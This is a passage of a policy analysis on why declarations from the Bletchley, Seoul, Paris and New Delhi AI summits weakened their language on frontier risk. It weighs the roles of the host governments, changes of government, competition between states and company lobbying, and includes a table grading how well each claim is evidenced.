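France supported some rules for AI. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," President Emmanuel Macron said at the summit, according to the BBC. CSIS reports that he described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. He also promoted French nuclear power to the industry with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". These priorities reflected the government's wish to present France as Europe's leader in AI, and they did not include controlling frontier models.

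France apparently accepted that the United States would not sign rather than drop its language on the environment and the United Nations. It could therefore also have kept a sentence on frontier risk if it had wanted one.

The host's agenda does not explain every change. The early Paris promise to monitor progress and the name "AI Safety Commons" both disappeared during drafting. The hosts had included little about safety to begin with, and these losses suggest that bargaining probably weakened the texts further.

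### Changes of government

The British and American governments both changed between Seoul and Paris, which fits the timing of the drop. The new American administration is the most likely reason the US refused to sign. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, thought the Paris summit was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities", and admitted he had underestimated the speed and scale of the change. CSIS found that Vice President JD Vance agreed with Macron's move away from rights and risks, despite their differences over regulation.

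The two host countries, however, had the same leaders throughout. Macron and Narendra Modi were in office when France and India endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and both later hosted summits whose declarations hardly mentioned frontier risk. The French agenda also took shape before the American election.

Labour had promised binding rules, so the change of government should, if anything, have led Britain to demand stronger language. The new government's complaint about the Paris text fits that promise, but its endorsement of the New Delhi text does not.

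The American change may have mattered more in New Delhi. If India wanted Washington's signature in 2026, it had good reason to use the word "voluntary" ten times in the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that by endorsing the declaration, the Trump administration showed some openness to voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding international rules. No public document shows that India chose the wording to secure American support.

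### Commercial and strategic competition

Governments were already competing over AI in 2023. The US tightened its limits on chip sales to China while officials were negotiating the Bletchley declaration, and China endorsed the text anyway. Competition can therefore explain the later drop only if it intensified or began to influence the summits more.

There is some evidence that competition changed the texts. Investment announcements were a large part of both the Paris and New Delhi summits. CSIS saw the "power plays" in Paris as a sign that AI was increasingly a source of geopolitical competition. A host that is courting investors has an obvious reason not to begin with a warning of catastrophe. If this is right, competition affected the texts mainly by changing what hosts wanted.

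The enforcement problem that Downs and colleagues describe applies better to the companies than to the declarations. A company that promises to stop developing a model can lose a lot by keeping its promise if rivals continue, and OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned competitors when they loosened their commitments. The governments meeting in Paris and New Delhi left out descriptions of hazards, which they could have repeated with much less sacrifice.

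Rivals can also share an interest in naming a danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in RUSI that no leading country wants criminals or other non-state groups to use powerful models to disrupt critical infrastructure. China, the US and Britain have far more computer systems to protect than any such group. The Seoul ministers' paragraph on weapons, which covers only non-state actors, shows that governments could agree on specific language about a shared threat.

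### Company lobbying

Companies had opportunities to influence the summit texts. They attended the summits, and several were valuable to the host governments as investors or national champions. But no public source records a company asking a government to remove or soften a phrase in a declaration. This is only weak evidence that none did, since such lobbying usually happens in private.

Companies' public actions are mixed evidence of what they wanted. They signed a demanding text at Seoul but did not present their safety frameworks on the main stage in Paris. Yet according to CSIS, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry wanted a weak text.

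Companies also had less reason to fight a declaration than a law, and one with a limited lobbying budget would get more for its money by lobbying on legislation in Brussels or Sacramento. The Bletchley Declaration's line about their "particularly strong responsibility" may have been unwelcome to some of them, but it required nothing and stayed in the text.

### How strong the evidence is about each actor

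Claims about who weakened the texts rest on evidence of very different quality. In the next table, "documented" means a public document or an on-the-record statement supports the claim, "reported" means it comes from unnamed sources, and "inferred" means someone deduced it from an actor's interests or from the timing.

Accounts of the American objections in Paris belong in the middle group. Neither RUSI's summary of the Times report nor The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* names a source for them.

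| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| France planned a summit with little on frontier risk | Documented | French note to EU ministers, November 2024 |
| India centred its summit on access and use | Documented | The declaration and official statements |
| Britain found the Paris text too thin | Documented as its stated reason | Government statement |
| Britain refused to sign in order to stay close to Washington | Inferred | Timing; Britain denied it |
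| The US opposed any mention of existential risk in Paris | Reported | The Times, relayed by RUSI |
| China had the Bletchley language on control softened | Inferred | Its absence from the sharper Seoul text |
| The US had the New Delhi text softened | Inferred | Its earlier objections; an analyst's mention of unspecified "external pressure" |
| Companies had a declaration softened | Inferred | Their interests alone |

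The documented claims are mostly about hosts, partly because hosts publish more than guests do. This may make hosts look more influential than they were. A government that quietly asked for a deletion would leave little trace in the public record. If governments released their written comments, such as those Austria sent on the Paris draft, several of these grades could change.

### The case that priorities widened for good reasons

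Some observers would say the later texts are broader rather than weaker, because the summits began with an unusually narrow subject and widened as more countries took part. Brookings attributes the change to many countries wanting to benefit from AI and fearing that costs, regulation or unsuitable systems will exclude them. India opened its summit to 300,000 people. A government that represents farmers, students and software engineers can reasonably want a declaration about what AI could do for them.

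Safety work also continued elsewhere. Brookings reports that a second version of the OECD's reporting system for the Hiroshima AI Process is under way. The network of safety institutes still works on testing methods, and Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. Specialists may well do this work better than ministers. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in RUSI that separate security talks would suit the Trump administration better, because they could concentrate on the most advanced models and would not require broad regulation.

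This reading is convincing about the subjects that hosts added, but less so about those they left out, because the Seoul ministers had combined both kinds in one statement. There is also no sign that governments planned to move the work on severe risks elsewhere. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Belfield still expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate the new national rules on frontier AI. The Paris signatories could have named a body to take over the work. They mentioned the planned UN dialogue and scientific panel, but gave neither the job of following up on severe risks.

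Having several forums can also cause conflict. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding instruments often work against each other, whereas earlier scholars mostly treated them as alternatives or complements. An opponent of the EU's binding rules could now quote the New Delhi declaration, which the EU endorsed, on the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

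The other bodies have also taken over only part of the work the summits started. They cover testing methods and company reporting. The OECD has collected opinions on thresholds, but no group of governments has taken responsibility for agreeing on them, and no international body is responsible for asking the remaining Seoul signatories for their safety frameworks.
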